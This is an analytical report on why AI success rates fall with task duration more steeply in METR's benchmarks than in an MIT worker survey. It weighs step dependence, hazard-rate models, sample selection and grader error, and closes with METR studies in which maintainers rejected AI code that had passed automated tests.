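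These questions filter out implausible scenarios, but they don't test whether the information in a scenario would normally arrive in that form. A worker may find the factory scenario entirely realistic and still know that no one at work would give her all the requirements in a single paragraph. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the information a model needs may be difficult or costly in practice.

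The screening may explain why success rates are among the highest in repair and maintenance (69%), construction (68%) and farming (68%), and lowest in legal work (50%). Much of the work in the first three groups is physical, and only the written part can enter the survey, while legal work is mostly text. Perhaps the paperwork in a manual job is easier than a lawyer's. None of the four groups has a slope that differs significantly from zero, but each has fewer than 1,000 ratings, too few to show whether heavier screening also makes the curve flatter.

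### Work that professionals have already done

Two other test sets start from finished work instead of task descriptions. OpenAI built one of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations with high total wages in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. An occupation qualified only if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital. This screen resembles MIT's, but it selects work that people do on a computer rather than work that AI would help with.

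The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on work from their own jobs. Each has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product for comparison. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. Models may have to deliver slides, spreadsheets or design files, and the OpenAI models could search the web and run code. The collection excludes manual work and tasks that require proprietary software, confidential personal data or communication with other people. The requests also give the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues withheld some of it, the models did worse, so complete instructions raise the curve. They would also change its slope if missing context lowered scores more on long tasks than on short ones.

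At the launch in September 2025, experts compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. In the headline result, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Reviewers also estimated how long each task takes, so this success rate could in principle be plotted against task length, but the main results don't include the slope of that curve.

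*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that were mostly paid work for clients. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers, for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere on the web and a few they commissioned. The final 240 projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. They took a person a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

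For practical reasons, Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 were eligible and 23 appear in the final set. They did not select projects by how well AI would do them, but the browser requirement probably lowered the curve, because it favoured visual work and removed some software work, which current models do comparatively well.

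In October 2025, the best AI agent produced work at least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client, on 2.5% of the projects. This headline result is again a success rate, and it represents about six successes (own arithmetic) on the 230 projects in the private test set, far too few for a reliable slope. Newer models have since replaced those tested for both launches, so neither figure describes what AI can do now. The figures are still useful for comparing the two sources because they came out only about a month apart.

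The difference between 47.6% and 2.5% is far too large for task length to explain. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. At METR's average slope, that would lower a 47.6% success rate to about 21%, and at MIT's slope to about 43%. Lowering it to 2.5% would take a slope of −5.8 per tenfold increase in duration, almost three times as steep as METR's average (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough, because it uses average durations and the evaluators applied somewhat different standards. But most of the difference must come from what the tasks involve and how the evaluators judged them. A single line drawn through the two averages would be very steep and might not describe the tasks in either set.

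### Tasks that users bring

The Anthropic Economic Index takes its tasks from people's use of Claude rather than from task writers. The January 2026 report draws on one million conversations in the Claude app and one million transcripts from the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software, all from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude itself analysed the anonymised transcripts and estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the task had succeeded.

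Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take humans longer, and noted the similarity to tests such as METR's. The launch results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't relate success to duration. That decline alone doesn't settle the disagreement between METR and MIT, since both of their curves fall too.

Even a precise slope from these data would be hard to compare with METR's, because users decide which tasks Claude gets. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of suitable tasks and 10% of unsuitable ones, whatever their length, and short tasks are much more likely to be suitable. Users have some idea which tasks are suitable and don't give Claude most of the others. The table shows how this selection changes the curve (my own arithmetic on invented data).

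| | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | Slope per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks, out of 100 | 80 | 20 | |
| Success rate if users bring every task | 66% | 24% | −1.82 |
| Success rate if users hold back nine in ten unsuitable tasks | 78% | 60% | −0.88 |
| Success rate if users bring only suitable tasks | 80% | 80% | 0 |

When users hold back nine out of ten unsuitable tasks, the slope falls by half, although Claude's abilities are the same in every row. The effect is larger for long tasks because more of them are unsuitable. In the earlier formula, a/b rises with duration.

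Other habits can flatten the curve further. In a conversation, a user can divide a long job into steps and correct mistakes along the way, which helps more with a ten-hour task than with a two-minute one. People may also do easy short tasks themselves and turn to Claude only when they are stuck. The short tasks in the data would then be harder than short tasks in general, and the success rate for them would be lower.

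But users also have a reason to take bigger risks with long tasks. Someone who could save a whole day may well try a task that has only a one in four chance of working, while saving two minutes may not justify the time it takes to write the request and check the answer, even when the odds are good. These riskier attempts add failures at the long end of the data and make the curve steeper. The incentive seems to be real, as The Decoder reports that the more complex tasks in the January data offered larger time savings but failed more often.

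Transcripts can't show which of these effects is stronger, because they don't include the tasks people never brought to Claude. The tasks people bring also change as they learn what Claude is good at, so the curve can move or change slope even if the model stays the same. Anthropic (2026), a follow-up report, examined how usage in one week of February 2026 differed from the earlier sample.

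## Why tasks made of dependent steps give steep curves

A ten-hour task may be a series of steps that each rely on the one before, so that a single mistake spoils the result, or it may be ten hours of similar work in which a few mistakes do little harm. If METR's test set has more tasks of the first kind and the MIT survey has more of the second, their curves would differ even for the same AI systems.

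### The chain argument

Suppose a task has N steps, every step must succeed, and errors stay uncorrected. The probability of success is then the product of the step probabilities:

p = q1 × q2 × ... × qN

If every step has the same probability q of success and the steps fail independently, the probability of completing all N steps is q to the power N. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. If its error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, its success on 1,000-step tasks rises to 37%, while its success on ten-step tasks rises only to 99% (own arithmetic). Mertens and colleagues describe this compounding of errors as a prominent view of how language models fail and as the reasoning behind the crashing-waves picture.

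### A constant hazard and its half-life

The chain argument is based on steps, but the published curves use human time. The simplest way to connect them is to assume that each minute of human work contains the same number of steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this assumption to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model uses the hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given moment among attempts that haven't failed yet. The concept comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. In Ord's model, the hazard is the same for every minute a person would need to do the task.

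To derive the curve, divide a task of duration T into n short pieces, each with a failure probability of λT/n, where λ is the hazard. The probability of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n) to the power n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

p = exp( −λT )

The probability of success therefore halves each time the duration grows by ln(2)/λ. Ord calls this duration the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. It equals the 50% time horizon and is measured in human working time. Doubling a task's duration squares the probability of success, so an agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

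A constant hazard fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon, for example, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. In METR's 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six systems. He judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, although they have one adjustable number instead of two.

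If its hazard were constant, with a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed at 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It succeeded in 4% of its attempts at METR's eight-hour research-engineering problems, and a logistic curve through its two horizons predicts 11% (own arithmetic). The comparison is weak because there are only seven such problems, but it agrees with the 80% horizon. The model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard implies, so its real curve is flatter.

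Human results depart much further from a constant hazard. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4% (own arithmetic). Ord puts the prediction at 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the duration doubles, whereas his model requires squaring it. He suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The human curve also combines testers of different ability, which would flatten it even if nobody corrected any mistakes.

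### When steps accumulate more slowly than time

A critical step is one whose failure ruins the whole task. Longer tasks may contain fewer critical steps per hour. To allow for this, let their number grow as a power k of duration:

p = exp( −C × T^k )

C sets how likely the system is to fail on a task of unit duration. With k = 1, the hazard is constant. With k = 0.5, a task has to be four times as long to contain twice as many critical steps. Differentiating the log-odds gives the slope at any success rate:

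slope per tenfold increase = 2.303 × k × ln(p) / (1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, the slope is −3.2k, so dividing a measured slope by −3.2 gives an estimate of k. When a task becomes ten times as long, the number of critical steps grows by a factor of 10^k. The values in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Curve | Slope per tenfold | k | Critical steps in a task ten times as long |
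|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | −3.2 | 1 | 10 times as many |
| METR, average of systems | −2.0 | 0.63 | 4.2 times as many |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | 0.44 | 2.7 times as many |
| MIT, all models | −0.27 | 0.08 | 1.2 times as many |

The estimates of k are approximate, because this curve is not a straight line in log-odds. Matching the curve to METR's typical 50% and 80% horizons instead of the slope gives a k of 0.7 and five times as many steps. Matching it at the survey's average success rate of 60% hardly changes the MIT result. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve of this form directly to their ratings and again found that duration had only a weak effect.

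Over a hundredfold increase in duration, the number of critical steps would grow 18 times on METR's tasks but only 1.5 times on MIT's (own arithmetic). A 50-hour task in the MIT survey would then be only slightly easier to ruin with a single mistake than a half-hour one. The 700-word limit on answers makes this more plausible. The five-minute restaurant bill may even leave less room for error than the nine-month training programme, because a wrong tax rate or a dish charged twice makes the total wrong, while a training programme with a weak paragraph can still be usable.

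Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI systems as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so no single k describes the tasks at all lengths.

### The MIT derivation

Mertens and colleagues derive the logistic curve itself from a similar account of failure. They assume that a task of duration T requires N critical actions, where N grows as T to the power γ:

N = N0 × T^γ

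A model can perform some number B of critical actions before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. B varies from attempt to attempt. Its logarithm is the sum of the model's robustness, meaning how long a chain it can typically sustain, and a random term that follows a logistic distribution with spread σ. (The full version adds a term for each domain, which moves the curve up or down.) The result is

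log-odds = ( robustness − log10(N0) − γ × log10(T) ) / σ

The slope, −γ/σ, is steep when dependent steps accumulate quickly, and flat when they accumulate slowly or when unexplained variation is large. Mertens and colleagues suggest that slopes differ between job families because their tasks differ in how sequentially coupled they are, meaning how much later steps depend on earlier ones. They present this as one possible interpretation, and their empirical results do not depend on it.

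The power-law calculation is roughly the special case in which σ is 0.31, since dividing γ by 0.31 gives about 3.2 times γ. In that case, the only randomness is in when the first fatal error occurs. In the MIT version, σ also includes everything else that makes outcomes vary among tasks of the same duration, such as a hidden trap in one scenario or disagreement among human judges.

### Loose coupling or noise?

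The data determine only the ratio of γ to σ. A slope of −0.27 follows from γ = 0.08 and σ = 0.31, which would mean that long tasks have hardly more critical steps than short ones. It also follows from γ = 1 and σ = 3.7, which would mean that the number of critical steps grows in proportion to duration but outcomes are extremely noisy (own arithmetic). Both pairs of values predict the same success rate at every duration, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which pair is correct.

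The second version is hard to believe if σ describes only the models. With σ at 3.7, half of all attempts would fail either before 1/12,000 of the typical chain length or after more than 12,000 times that length. For METR's average slope, with γ again at 1, that factor is 3.5 (own arithmetic). But a mixture of moderate noise and fairly loose coupling would also fit, and several of the MIT results suggest that the slope reflects more than coupling.

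Larger models have a slope of −0.32 and smaller ones −0.23, although both answered scenarios from the same pool. In the derivation, γ is a property of the tasks, so it should not depend on which model attempts them. The difference would have to come from σ, which would be about 40% higher for the smaller models (own arithmetic).

The order of the job families is also unexpected. Personal care and service has the steepest slope, −0.39, while computer and mathematical jobs have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the whole survey. If METR's curve were steep because software work consists of long chains, we would expect software jobs to stand out in the survey too. Perhaps they don't because writing an answer about a software problem takes a much shorter chain of steps than building a working program. The estimate for personal care has a standard error of 0.11, so its lead over the other families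 may be chance.

In the derivation, the yearly gain in log-odds is the yearly growth of robustness divided by σ, so it does not depend on γ. If MIT's tasks differed from METR's only in γ, log-odds would have risen equally fast on both, but they rose 4.4 times as fast on METR's tasks at the 2024 pace. If robustness grew at the same rate on both, σ must be 4.4 times as large in the MIT data. Given the slope of −0.31 for MIT's leading models, the same models used to calculate the yearly gain, γ would be only about a third smaller than on METR's tasks (own arithmetic). Noise would then account for most of the gap between the slopes.

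That conclusion assumes that robustness grew equally fast in both studies, which is doubtful. Developers can more easily train AI systems on work that a program can score, and METR's agents had tools that the MIT models lacked. If robustness grew 4.4 times as fast on METR's tasks, σ could be the same in both studies, and loose coupling would explain the whole gap.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show how much of the unexplained variation is luck. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, every attempt had the same outcome. A curve that treats every attempt as independent predicts about 60%. Much of METR's unexplained variation therefore consists of lasting differences between tasks. The MIT survey doesn't allow this comparison because each selected model answered a scenario only once.

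### Repair, separate parts and volume

The chain argument assumes that mistakes stay in the work. Agents can often correct them, but this doesn't necessarily flatten the curve. Suppose an agent makes errors at a constant rate and repairs 90% of them on tasks of any length. The rate of fatal errors falls to a tenth, so the half-life becomes ten times as long, and the curve moves right without changing its slope. Repair flattens the curve only if it works better on longer tasks, perhaps because they have more intermediate results that reveal mistakes. METR's k of 0.63 would result if the number of steps grew in proportion to duration while each tenfold increase in duration cut the share of errors left unrepaired by 58% (own arithmetic).

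Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts to look for changes in how agents deal with mistakes. In 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did this in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These numbers are hard to compare because o1 solved more tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. The counts suggest that newer agents recover from mistakes more often, but they don't show whether recovery improves with task duration.

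Differences in how easily the models could correct mistakes probably don't explain the gap between the two studies. METR's agents saw the result of each command and could try again, yet their curve is steeper. The MIT models had to submit a single answer, with no way to test it beyond their own checking before they replied.

Tolerance for partial failure has a larger effect. The table shows the chance that a whole report is acceptable under two standards, if the AI system gets each section right or wrong independently (own arithmetic).

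| Standard | Chance of getting each section right | 10 sections | 100 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every section right | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| At least 80% of sections right | 90% | 93% | 99.9% |
| At least 80% of sections right | 75% | 53% | 15% |

A longer report is much more likely to fail when every section has to be right. If the reader tolerates some errors, good and bad luck average out over a longer report, so the extra length tends to help a system whose usual quality is above the standard and hurt one whose usual quality is below it. The curve for a set of long tasks with many separate parts could therefore fall, stay flat or even rise.

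METR's suite also includes tasks that allow for partial failure. Its eight-hour research-engineering problems have continuous scores, and an attempt counts as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In some, the goal is to make a program faster. An agent can try several ideas and keep the best, so a failed idea uses up time but doesn't ruin the result. METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of the publicly available problems and in 86% of attempts at a fourth. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 12 hours, it would have succeeded in only 63% of attempts at eight-hour tasks (own arithmetic).

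Other tasks take a long time because they involve a lot of similar work, such as classifying 5,000 customer complaints by the same ten rules. If an AI system's errors are independent and the client accepts none, each added complaint lowers the chance of success, as an added step does in a chain. But errors in repetitive work are often linked. A system that interprets the rules correctly will classify nearly every complaint correctly, while one that misinterprets a rule will get the same kind of complaint wrong each time. In the extreme case, the whole job succeeds or fails together, and adding complaints doesn't change the odds. Extra length has little effect on difficulty when it adds few new demands. For example, a longer video may take more time to watch without making questions about it harder to answer.

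### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes new fits to METR's data that use a Weibull curve, which has the same power-law form as above. The fitted k was significantly below 1 for every AI system, with most values near 0.6, and was 0.37 for human testers. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail in each further minute once it has got through the early part of a task.

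For a given horizon, a lower k raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. If two workers both have a one-hour horizon, one with a k of 0.6 has a 6% chance of success on a ten-hour task, while one with a k of 0.37 has a 20% chance. On a six-minute task, their chances are 84% and 74% (own arithmetic). The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters most at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on the logistic curve, and the data don't clearly favour either. METR likewise found that the two curves predict held-out results about equally well.

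Ord's conclusion about what happens within a task has another problem, which he had already raised in a footnote to the 2025 paper. When tasks have different constant hazards, the hazard averaged over them appears to fall, because the system tends to fail the high-hazard tasks early and those that remain are mostly low-hazard. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes for a certain system and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The system would succeed at 87% of six-minute tasks, 45% of one-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks. The slope would be about −2.1, close to METR's average, although the hazard never changes within any task (own arithmetic).

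Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Tasks with constant but unequal hazards can produce any logistic curve with a slope of −2.3 or flatter, and so can tasks with rising hazards. A fitted Weibull k is only a lower limit on the k within individual tasks, so with each tenfold increase in duration, the number of critical steps could grow by a factor of more than 4 in METR's tasks and more than 1.2 in MIT's.

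If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same hazard. Because this holds for each task, it also holds for the average across tasks. In the example with two half-lives, both probabilities are 36% (own arithmetic). The curve for two successes in a row should therefore match the curve for a single success, shifted by one doubling of duration. The shift is at least one doubling if the average hazard falls, and at most one if it rises.

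Zhao measured this shift in two releases of METR's data. It was not clearly more than one doubling for any system, so the data give no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest systems in the older release, the shift was clearly less than one doubling. GPT-5's was 0.30 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. These estimates compare attempts from different batches, because attempts launched together may fail for a shared reason. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest systems have a shift clearly below one doubling when all tasks are included, but none does when only tasks timed by human testers are included.

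A rising hazard would be consistent with errors that compound as work goes on, but no one observed the same task at several lengths. Reading the result as a change within a task requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every duration. The small shift could instead mean that, across tasks, difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao proposes testing this by cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

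## How scoring by rule or by judgement changes the curve

Dependent steps are one possible reason for METR's steep curve. Mertens and colleagues suggest the curve may also be steep because METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, are relatively deterministic, while many tasks in their own survey are not. They consider this potentially more important than the other explanations they discuss, but they don't test it. "Deterministic" also has several meanings, which don't all affect a capability curve in the same way.

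### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A task may be deterministic because it has one specified result. In the MIT survey's restaurant bill task, for example, the prices, discounts and tax rates fix what each guest owes to the cent. A task may also be deterministic because a rule decides whether an attempt succeeded, as when a program runs tests on submitted code. Or people may call an AI system's performance on a task deterministic because repeated attempts end the same way.

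A task can have one of these properties without the others. A program could have checked the restaurant bill, but a worker judged it. METR's speed-optimisation problems have no single correct solution, yet a program scores them by timing the result. A system may also fail half its attempts at a sum that has only one right answer.

Mertens and colleagues' examples fit the first meaning best. But they also contrast their survey with earlier tests that use objective scoring criteria, so the second meaning is part of their argument. They don't use the third meaning, which is the subject of Nguyen and Fithian's figures on repeated attempts. Below, a deterministic task is one with a fixed specification and a result that a rule can check.

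The survey could help test the first meaning. Researchers could sort its scenarios into those with one right answer and those with many, then fit a curve to each group. Workers judged both groups on the same scale, so a difference in slope couldn't come from a change in scoring method. Mertens and colleagues report separate curves for job families and for groups of models, but not for this split.

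Sorting the scenarios wouldn't always be easy. In one, the manager of a 150-room hotel needs a weekend staff schedule with at most 760 working hours, no shift longer than ten hours and at least 12 hours of rest between shifts. A program could check these limits, but many different schedules would meet them. The survey's examples include one schedule that a worker rated well and one that a worker rated badly. The good one uses 514 hours and the bad one 402 (this report's calculation), so a rule that only counted hours would pass both. The worker who rated the bad schedule found it confusing and noted missing steps. That schedule also names no staff, so nobody can tell whether each person gets 12 hours of rest.

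### Where the survey draws the line

The workers in the MIT survey rated each answer as they thought a manager would, without being told that an AI model had written it. On the nine-point scale, an answer that scores 3 or less needs substantial or complete rework, and one that scores 4 to 6 is useful after editing. The table shows the slopes and success rates for the three higher scores.

| Lowest score that counts as success | Meaning | Success rate | Slope per tenfold |
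|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | −0.27 |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | −0.26 |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | −0.21 |

Raising the cut-off for success from 7 to 9 turns more than half of the successes into failures (by this report's own calculation) but does not make the curve steeper. A lenient cut-off therefore does not explain why the curve is flat.

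The three slopes are weaker evidence of whether the ratings are accurate, because they all come from the same ratings. A worker who overlooks a wrong tax rate may give the bill a 9, and the flawed bill then counts as a success at every threshold.

### How judging errors flatten a curve

Suppose an AI system really succeeds with probability p, and graders misjudge good and bad answers equally often, with probability e. They accept most of the good answers and a few of the bad ones:

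observed success rate = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If the real success rate rises by one percentage point, the observed rate rises by only 1 − 2e points. At a real rate of 50%, the observed rate is also 50%, so the same conversion between probability and log-odds applies to both. The slope at that point therefore shrinks by the same factor:

observed slope = (1 − 2e) × real slope

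The table shows our own calculations using this formula with a slope of −1.08, which Mertens and colleagues obtained from METR's data, and a slope of −2.0, METR's average for single systems.

| Share of answers misjudged | Observed success rates must lie between | −1.08 becomes | −2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% and 95% | −0.97 | −1.8 |
| 15% | 15% and 85% | −0.76 | −1.4 |
| 25% | 25% and 75% | −0.54 | −1.0 |
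| 37.5% | 37.5% and 62.5% | −0.27 | −0.5 |
| 43% | 43% and 57% | −0.15 | −0.28 |

Judging errors alone could flatten a slope of −1.08 to the MIT slope of −0.27 if graders misjudged 37.5% of all answers. Starting from a slope of −2.0, they would have to misjudge about 43%, which is close to tossing a coin. Errors flatten the curve more away from the 50% point, so slightly lower error rates could be enough there. At the survey's average success rate of 60%, the required rates are 32% for −1.08 and 36% for −2.0 (own arithmetic).

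Errors this large would also keep observed success rates close to 50%. If graders rejected 32% of good answers, even a perfect system could not score above 68%. But by the third quarter of 2025, the fitted success rate of leading models on five-minute tasks was approaching 80%. Graders who accept 80% of the answers to a group of tasks can't be rejecting more than 20% of the good ones.

Workers may accept bad answers more often than they reject good ones. But they could not have accepted more than 44% of bad answers on the longest tasks, because that was the fitted success rate of leading models from spring 2024 on those tasks. If both error rates were at their limits, the slope without errors would be about −0.73 (own arithmetic). That would be a large correction, but the slope would still be shallower than −1.08 and much shallower than −2.0. This is also an extreme case, since it requires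 every answer to the shortest tasks to have been good and every answer to the longest ones to have been bad.

Differences in strictness between workers can flatten the average curve even if each worker is perfectly consistent. If one worker accepts almost everything and another almost nothing, neither worker's ratings change much with task duration. Under a standard approximation for averaging logistic curves, workers' standards would need a standard deviation of about 6.6 in log-odds to reduce a slope of −1.08 to −0.27. About two-thirds of workers would then accept either more than 95% or less than 5% of average answers (own arithmetic). Such extreme standards are unlikely in the final data, because Mertens and colleagues excluded participants whose ratings hardly varied.

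These calculations assume that workers make errors equally often at every duration. Errors that become more common on long tasks can flatten the curve much more. Suppose a system really succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of ten-hour tasks, which gives a slope of −2.0. Graders recognise every good answer, but they also accept 10% of bad answers to one-hour tasks and 50% of bad answers to ten-hour tasks. The observed success rates are then 76% and 63%, and the slope is −0.59 (own arithmetic).

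The MIT survey plausibly contains this kind of error. A worker can check a restaurant bill by adding it up, but can't tell from reading a plan for a nine-month training programme whether the programme would work. A plan that looks sound may still fail for reasons that only appear when someone tries to carry it out. To measure this effect, researchers could plant known flaws in answers to short and long tasks and count how many the workers find.

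### How often graders disagree

Few studies know the true quality of the work, so they can't measure e directly. They can measure how often two graders agree. If both misjudge answers independently with probability e, they agree with probability

agreement = 1 − 2e × (1 − e)

Two graders who each misjudge 37.5% of answers would agree on 53% of them, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses (own arithmetic).

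Published agreement rates are usually higher. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare finished work from their own occupation. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The same agreement rate on pass-or-fail judgements would imply an error rate of about 18%. This is only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two reports is a different task from deciding whether one is good enough.

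Other studies use kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When half of the answers are good, kappa equals (1 − 2e)². Judging errors then shrink the slope at 50% success to √kappa times its error-free value.

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports moderate agreement (kappas of 0.45 to 0.64) among experts who scored conversations about conflict resolution and project management. The experts had first practised applying the scale over several rounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found much weaker agreement among eight trained raters, who worked in pairs and graded the same documents. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.21. Two other measures of agreement were higher, at 0.46 and 0.56, so 0.21 probably understates how well the raters agreed.

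| Graders and material | Published agreement | Implied share misjudged | −1.08 becomes | −2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts scoring conversations | kappa 0.45 to 0.64 | 10% to 16% | −0.72 to −0.86 | −1.3 to −1.6 |
| Professionals comparing finished work | 71% | 18% | −0.70 | −1.3 |
| Trained raters grading documents | kappa 0.21 | 27% | −0.49 | −0.92 |
| Needed to turn −1.08 into −0.27 | 53%, or kappa 0.06 | 37.5% | −0.27 | −0.50 |

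I calculated the last three columns myself. Even with the weakest agreement, the slope would be nearly twice as steep as MIT's. But agreement between graders doesn't necessarily mean they are right, because it also rises when two experts are fooled by the same confidently stated mistake.

Mertens and colleagues do not report a figure for agreement between raters. Their design would make one hard to calculate, because they collected 60,845 ratings for five answers to each of 12,078 scenarios, or about one rating per answer (own arithmetic).

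The final data include workers who failed none or one of four attention checks. The slope is −0.267 for those who failed none and −0.272 for those who failed one, so careless reading doesn't appear to flatten the curve.

Of the same two groups, the more attentive one sees more improvement in newer models. When the fit for all models includes release date, log-odds rise by 0.414 per year in its ratings and by 0.336 in the other group's. Random misjudgement would produce such a difference, because it makes good and bad models look more alike. It should also have flattened the less attentive group's slope by about a fifth. The estimates show no such flattening, but their standard errors are too large to rule it out (own arithmetic). The attention checks also can't show whether a careful worker can recognise a subtle mistake.

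Scoring by rule also produces errors. OpenAI notes that the tests in software projects can be too strict to serve as a general standard, because programmers write them to check one particular change. A correct solution that works differently may therefore fail. Bad tests also flatten METR's kind of curve, because they limit the success rate even on easy tasks. Grader errors would explain the gap only to the extent that they are more frequent than errors in METR's tests.

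Scoring by rule doesn't guarantee a steep curve either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, METR found that the time humans took to answer a question strongly predicted success for the older GPT-4 Turbo, but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR suggests that wrong answer keys might explain such weak relationships, but hasn't established the cause.

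### The same code under two standards

The best way to isolate the effect of scoring is to score the same work both by rule and by judgement. METR has done this for code in two studies.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) uses 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original programmers' tests, and its code passed all of the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 59 minutes. A system with that horizon and METR's average slope would succeed at about 44% of tasks of this length (own arithmetic). Under automatic scoring, the tasks were therefore about as hard as METR's usual tasks of the same length.

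METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, one per task, to see whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work. None met that standard. Every submission had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing tests, poor documentation or badly formatted code. Even the submissions that had passed all the original tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average.

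Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the study gives a very uncertain estimate of how often passing code is acceptable. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time (own arithmetic). The two projects also have unusually high standards. METR tested only one model, so the study can't show whether the two kinds of success grow at different rates.

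The second study is larger. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems scored by automated tests. The changes covered 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

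To see how strict the maintainers were, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which makes a rate of 34% count as 50%. Before this adjustment, AI success was 35 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. After it, the gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would have been rejected.

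The maintainers were experts on their own projects, yet they rejected almost a third of the human changes that those projects had already accepted, which is evidence of judging error. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that had since changed, or the lack of the automatic checks that maintainers normally have. Many of the rejected changes were also close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being accepted. The MIT workers can't have rejected good answers this often. If they had, the success rates in their survey could not have approached 80%.

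METR found weak signs that success also grew more slowly under human review. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance grew faster than test scores, though not significantly.

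Both studies show that human review can lower the curve, but their main results don't give its slope under each standard. The slope depends on whether reviewers reject a larger share of passing work on longer tasks. Suppose a system's code passes the tests on 88% of six-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks, which gives a slope of −2.0. If reviewers accept half of the passing code at every duration, the final success rates are 44%, 25% and 6%, and the average slope is −1.3. If they accept three-quarters of the passing code on six-minute tasks, half on one-hour tasks and a quarter on ten-hour tasks, the average slope is about −2.1, almost unchanged (own arithmetic).

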